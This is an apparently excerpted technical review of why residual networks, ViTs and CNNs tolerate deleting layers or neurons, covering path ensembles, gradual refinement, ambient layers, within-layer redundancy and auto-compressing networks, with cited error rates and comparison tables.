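In a residual network with two layers, information can skip both layers, pass through only the first, only the second, or both, which makes four paths. A residual network with n layers has 2^n paths. Deleting one layer removes every path through it and leaves 2^(n−1). A network without residual connections has only one path, so deleting any layer breaks it.

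Veit and colleagues compare the paths through a ResNet to an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several models and gets worse only gradually as models are removed. To test this, they deleted layers from a ResNet with 54 residual layers and from a 15-layer VGG, a plain CNN, both trained on CIFAR-10. Deleting any one layer reduced the VGG to random guessing. In the ResNet, deleting a layer had a noticeable effect only if that layer lowered the image resolution, and the effect was modest.

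Deleting several random layers from the ResNet raised its error smoothly. The error was about 6% for the intact network and around 20% with 10 layers deleted, and performance dropped severely with 20 deleted. Swapping the positions of layers also raised the error gradually.

Although a single deletion removes half of all the paths, it mainly removes long ones. The share of paths through x layers that survive d deletions is

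C(n − d, x) / C(n, x)

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x layers from n. For the 54-layer network, this gives:

| Layers on the path | Paths left after 1 deletion | Paths left after 10 deletions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 34% |
| 11 | 80% | 8% |
| 17 | 69% | 1.5% |
| 27 | 50% | 0.04% |

Veit and colleagues found that almost all the gradient reaching the start of the network during training came through paths of 5 to 17 layers, which make up 0.45% of all paths. They argue that these short paths are the ones that matter, and that many survive ten deletions. But a path that contributes little gradient could still contribute to the trained network's output. The researchers also trained a network on a random 23 of its 54 layers at a time, so that it used mainly short paths. Its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% after ordinary training. Long paths are therefore unnecessary for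 training this network, but the researchers tested it with all the paths restored.

The number of paths can't explain why some networks tolerate deletion much better than others. ViT-Base and DeiT-Base have the same number of paths, but their accuracy differed greatly after losing four layers. The number of paths also can't explain differences within a network, since deleting any one layer removes the same number of paths. The paths aren't separate models, because they share layers and because a non-linear g_2 doesn't process its two inputs independently.

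A smooth rise in error is also weak evidence against duplication. Losing the last copy of a concept should cause sudden failures on the images that depend on it, but averaging over many images and concepts could hide these failures. Tracking each class's error as layers are removed would be more informative.

*Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) offers indirect support for the ensemble view. A 14-layer network with ten parallel updates in each residual layer had an error of 6.42% on CIFAR-10. Two versions of a 110-layer ResNet with about as many parameters had errors of 6.61% and 6.37%. The task evidently did not require great depth, but the shallow network was trained separately, so its performance is only weak evidence of how the deep networks work. According to *On residual network depth* (2025), the work that introduced wide residual networks made a similar argument, attributing the small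 benefit of extra layers to "diminishing feature reuse".

### Gradual refinement

Late layers may also make small corrections to an answer that is already nearly right. In the networks that Jastrzębski and colleagues studied, the cosine similarity between a layer's update and the loss gradient was consistently negative, especially in later layers, so the updates tended to reduce the loss. When the researchers attached a classifier after each layer in the last part of the network, accuracy rose very gradually from layer to layer.

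They also examined borderline images, whose classification would switch between right and wrong if the predicted probability changed by less than 10%. In the last five layers of a 110-layer ResNet, the next layer corrected a significant share of the borderline images, while accuracy on the whole dataset hardly changed.

Refinement resembles duplication because several layers may add evidence for the same class, but no layer needs to hold a complete copy of the concept. Suppose five layers each add 1 point to the score for "zebra". The network can lose any two layers and still recognize an easy photograph that needs only 3 points, but it will miss a borderline photograph that needs all 5 after losing just one. Refinement therefore predicts that deleting a layer will mainly change the answers for borderline images, whatever concepts they contain. If another layer held a full backup, even those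 answers should stay the same.

If late layers all took the same kind of step, they might be able to share one set of weights. Jastrzębski and colleagues found that simply sharing weights made activations grow out of control and led to overfitting, although existing techniques reduced the problem. This is only weak evidence that the layers do different work, because the failure may come from how the network scales its activations.

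### Layers that the task doesn't need

Some layers may be expendable because the network is larger than the task requires. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, tested this by resetting one layer of a trained network to its initial random weights and leaving the others unchanged. They call a layer "ambient" if the reset has a negligible effect and "critical" if it does serious damage.

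In a small fully connected network that recognised handwritten digits, only the first layer was critical. The later layers tolerated being reset to their original random weights but not to new random ones, presumably because the rest of the network had adapted to the originals. The critical layers were also near the input in VGG networks, but they were spread throughout ResNets. How far a layer's weights had moved during training didn't clearly predict whether it was critical.

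A VGG can still work after its later layers are reset, but Veit and colleagues found that deleting any layer from their VGG destroyed its performance. A random layer in a plain network still passes information forward in a form that later layers may be able to use, so a layer can be essential even when what it learned is unnecessary.

The table gives error rates in percent for four of the networks. The third column averages the effect of resetting one residual layer, excluding the first in each stage (a group of layers working at the same resolution). The last column is for a network trained from scratch with only the first residual layer of each stage, so the result is the same for every ResNet.

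| Network and dataset | Intact | One layer reset | Trained without the layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 8.4 | 9.8 | 9.2 |
| ResNet-152, CIFAR-10 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 9.2 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 34.7 | 38.5 | 41.5 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 31.7 | 32.4 | 41.5 |

On CIFAR-10, the extra layers of ResNet-152 reduce the error by only 0.7 points, so much of its tolerance there probably comes from spare capacity. On ImageNet, they reduce the error by almost 10 points, yet resetting one of them raises it by only 0.7 points on average. So the layers are useful as a group, even though most are expendable individually.

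Resetting a single ambient layer is harmless, but Zhang and colleagues found that resetting all of them together generally wasn't, which suggests that these layers aren't simply unnecessary. Resetting about half of the layers, such as every other one, worked much better. Backups in neighbouring layers could explain this, since every reset layer would keep a trained neighbour. But the trained layers might also be correcting the disturbance from one reset layer before it reaches the next one.

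The results fit the prediction about task difficulty better. Wider fully connected networks had more robust layers, and the effect was weaker on CIFAR-10 than on the easier handwritten digits. In small ResNets, many residual layers that tolerated a reset on CIFAR-10 were sensitive to it on ImageNet. Duplication could produce the same pattern if wide networks have room for copies, so the joint resets are the better test.

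### Redundancy within a layer

When pruning removes only units, copies within the same layer could be enough to preserve accuracy. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, tested how many neurons a classifier needs from one layer. They took random subsets of a network's penultimate layer and trained a linear classifier on each subset. Their measure is

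DR = 1 − f / N

where N is the number of neurons in the layer and f is the smallest subset size that reaches, on average, a chosen share δ of the full layer's accuracy. A score of 0.9 means that a random tenth of the neurons is enough. They estimated each average from five random subsets. The table gives the scores for δ = 0.9 in three networks trained on ImageNet.

| Network | Neurons in the layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
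|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small (16-pixel squares) | 384 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| VGG-16 | 4,096 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

For ResNet-50, about 205 random neurons are enough for CIFAR-10, but the Flowers test, which has 102 classes, needs about 1,640. The required number also depends on the layer's width. When Nanda and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with only eight neurons in this layer, it needed more than 90% of them.

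These results could occur without duplicate neurons. Suppose each of 2,048 neurons is a different mixture of the same 50 signals. A classifier could then recover all 50 signals from almost any 50 neurons, even though no two neurons respond alike. In support of this, Nanda and colleagues found that random subsets of more than 20% of the neurons did about as well as the same number of principal components, the directions along which the layer's activations vary most.

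In these experiments, the rest of the network stayed intact and each subset of neurons had its own newly trained classifier. The results show that the information is spread widely within the layer, but not that the original network would work after losing the other neurons. They also can't explain why a network still works without a whole layer, because deleting the layer also deletes every copy in it. If redundancy within layers were the main reason for tolerance, removing part of every layer should be much safer than deleting a few whole layers, as it was for the multimodal models that lost up to 30% of their parameters.

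Average accuracy also hides uneven losses across classes. Nanda and colleagues measured this unevenness with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all classes have the same accuracy. The coefficient rose as they dropped neurons, because the damage was concentrated in a few classes. For example, if one of ten classes falls from 90% to 40% accuracy and the rest stay at 90%, average accuracy falls only to 85%. A pruned network's average accuracy can therefore barely change even when the network has become unreliable for some users.

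### Relevant and replaceable channels

Even if a channel holds information that is important to the task, it may be expendable if other channels in its layer hold the same information. Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026), in *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, measured these properties separately in three CNNs trained on CIFAR-100. A channel's task relevance depends on its correlation with the margin, the score for the right class minus the highest score for a wrong one. Its overlap with the other channels is the average of

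−½ log(1 − ρ²)

where ρ is its correlation with each of them in turn. They also measured how much of the variation in the layer's input the channel captures.

In untrained networks, the amount of input variation a channel captured was strongly correlated with its relevance to the task, at about 0.7 in two of them. In the trained networks, the average correlation within a layer was only 0.01, so pruning by relevance would remove different channels than pruning by how much input variation each channel captures.

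A channel can have a near-copy in its layer and still have a low average overlap with the other channels. Suppose two channels are in different layers, each with 101 channels. The first has a correlation of 0.9 with one peer and 0 with the other 99, which gives an average overlap of 0.008. The second has a correlation of 0.15 with all 100 peers, which gives an average of 0.011. The second appears more redundant, although only the first has a near-copy.

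In a more direct test, Safaai and colleagues removed 2,720 channels one at a time, without retraining, and reconstructed missing channels from their peers. When removal did more than trivial damage, inserting a reconstruction from the eight best peers helped in 84.3% of cases and reversed a median of 68.7% of the damage. Among channels of similar task relevance, the quality of the reconstruction predicted the recovery (rank correlation 0.22), but input capture and relevance didn't. In deeper layers, replacing a channel more often required a combination of peers than a single duplicate.

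These results show that other channels often hold the missing information, but the network didn't use it to prevent the damage, as a true backup would have. The researchers had to calculate the reconstruction and put it where the missing channel had been.

Safaai and colleagues also compared pruning methods over a range of pruning levels. The best method based on input capture or overlap beat the best method based on relevance by 6.6 to 10.1 percentage points, depending on the network. Part of this advantage may come from removing channels that capture little variation, which is closer to the small-update explanation than to redundancy. In VGG-16, ranking channels by the size of their weights worked even better. All these measures compare channels within a layer, so they don't show whether a channel in another layer could replace a removed one.

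### Training and network design

Training can change a network's tolerance of pruning without changing its depth. Dropout and stochastic depth, which skips random layers during training, seem likely to help because they force a network to work with parts missing. Veit and colleagues found that stochastic depth made their ResNet only slightly more tolerant of losing a single layer, but the ordinary version already tolerated nearly all such deletions, which left little room for improvement. Deleting many layers at once would have been a better test.

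Dropout had even less effect on redundancy within a layer. Nanda and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-50 with dropout strengths from 0.1 to 0.8 and found almost no difference between them. Adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the network, increased redundancy. In the ViTs they compared, training on a larger version of ImageNet also increased it.

The evidence on self-supervision and distillation is mostly indirect. DINOv2 and DINOv3 both used self-supervised training, but only DINOv2 tolerated deletion well, so self-supervision alone does not make a network tolerant. The comparison can't isolate the effect of distillation in DINOv3 because the models also differ in size and training data.

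Dorovatas, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos (2025), in *Auto-Compressing Networks*, made later layers removable by changing the connections. Each layer receives only the previous layer's output instead of the accumulated stream, and the network adds all the layers' outputs at the end:

x_i = f_i(x_{i−1}), and y = x_0 + x_1 + … + x_L

The direct connection to the output gives early layers a strong training signal, so they tend to learn as much of the task as they can. Later layers then contribute only what is still missing.

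A toy network with three layers of one weight each shows the effect. Dorovatas and colleagues trained it to double its input. With residual connections, the output is (1 + w_1)(1 + w_2)(1 + w_3)x, and the weights were typically about 0.26 each. With the new connections, the output is (1 + w_1 + w_1w_2 + w_1w_2w_3)x, and the weights were typically about 0.9, 0.11 and 0. Deleting the third layer reduces the residual network's output from 2x to about 1.59x, but hardly changes the other network's output. Neither network has another layer that can make up for the loss of its first.

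The same change worked in a 12-layer ViT trained on ImageNet. It reached its full accuracy of about 71% using only the first six layers, while an ordinary ViT needed all 12 to do as well. The changed ViT took 700 epochs to train and the ordinary one took 300. A different kind of image network trained on CIFAR-10 needed 8 layers for two classes, 10 for five and 12 for ten, while the residual version always used its full depth.

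The removable layers in these networks aren't copies, since the early layers produce a good answer without them. However, Dorovatas and colleagues tested stopping the network early, not removing a layer from the middle. An ordinary ViT that needs its last layer for a good answer might still tolerate losing its fifth layer. The experiments therefore show that training and connections can make layers expendable, but not that they are the reason ordinary ViTs have expendable layers.

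### Comparing the predictions

If duplication across layers explains the tolerance, removing one copy of a concept should do little harm, while removing all the copies should cause failures on images that depend on it. Most of the other explanations can be true of the same network, and several can apply to the same layer. For example, a late layer might refine the answer with a small update and also duplicate a concept from a neighbouring layer. Training is more a cause of the other conditions than a competing explanation.

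| Explanation | Prediction that differs from duplication across layers | Can both hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Small updates | Damage depends on a layer's effect on the output, and the damage from separate removals roughly adds up | Yes, if the small update is also a copy |
| Many short paths | Damage grows smoothly with the number of layers removed and depends little on which ones they are | Yes, if different paths hold the same concepts |
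| Gradual refinement | Removing a layer mainly affects borderline images, whatever concepts they contain | Yes, if some steps repeat earlier ones |
| Layers that the task doesn't need | Expendable layers remain expendable when removed together, and harder tasks leave fewer of them | Yes, but not as explanations for the same concept in the same task |
| Redundancy within a layer | Thinning layers is safe, but deleting a whole layer is not | Yes, because they protect against different kinds of pruning |
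| Training and network design | Tolerance can change at a fixed depth even if the number of copies doesn't | Yes, and training may also create the copies |
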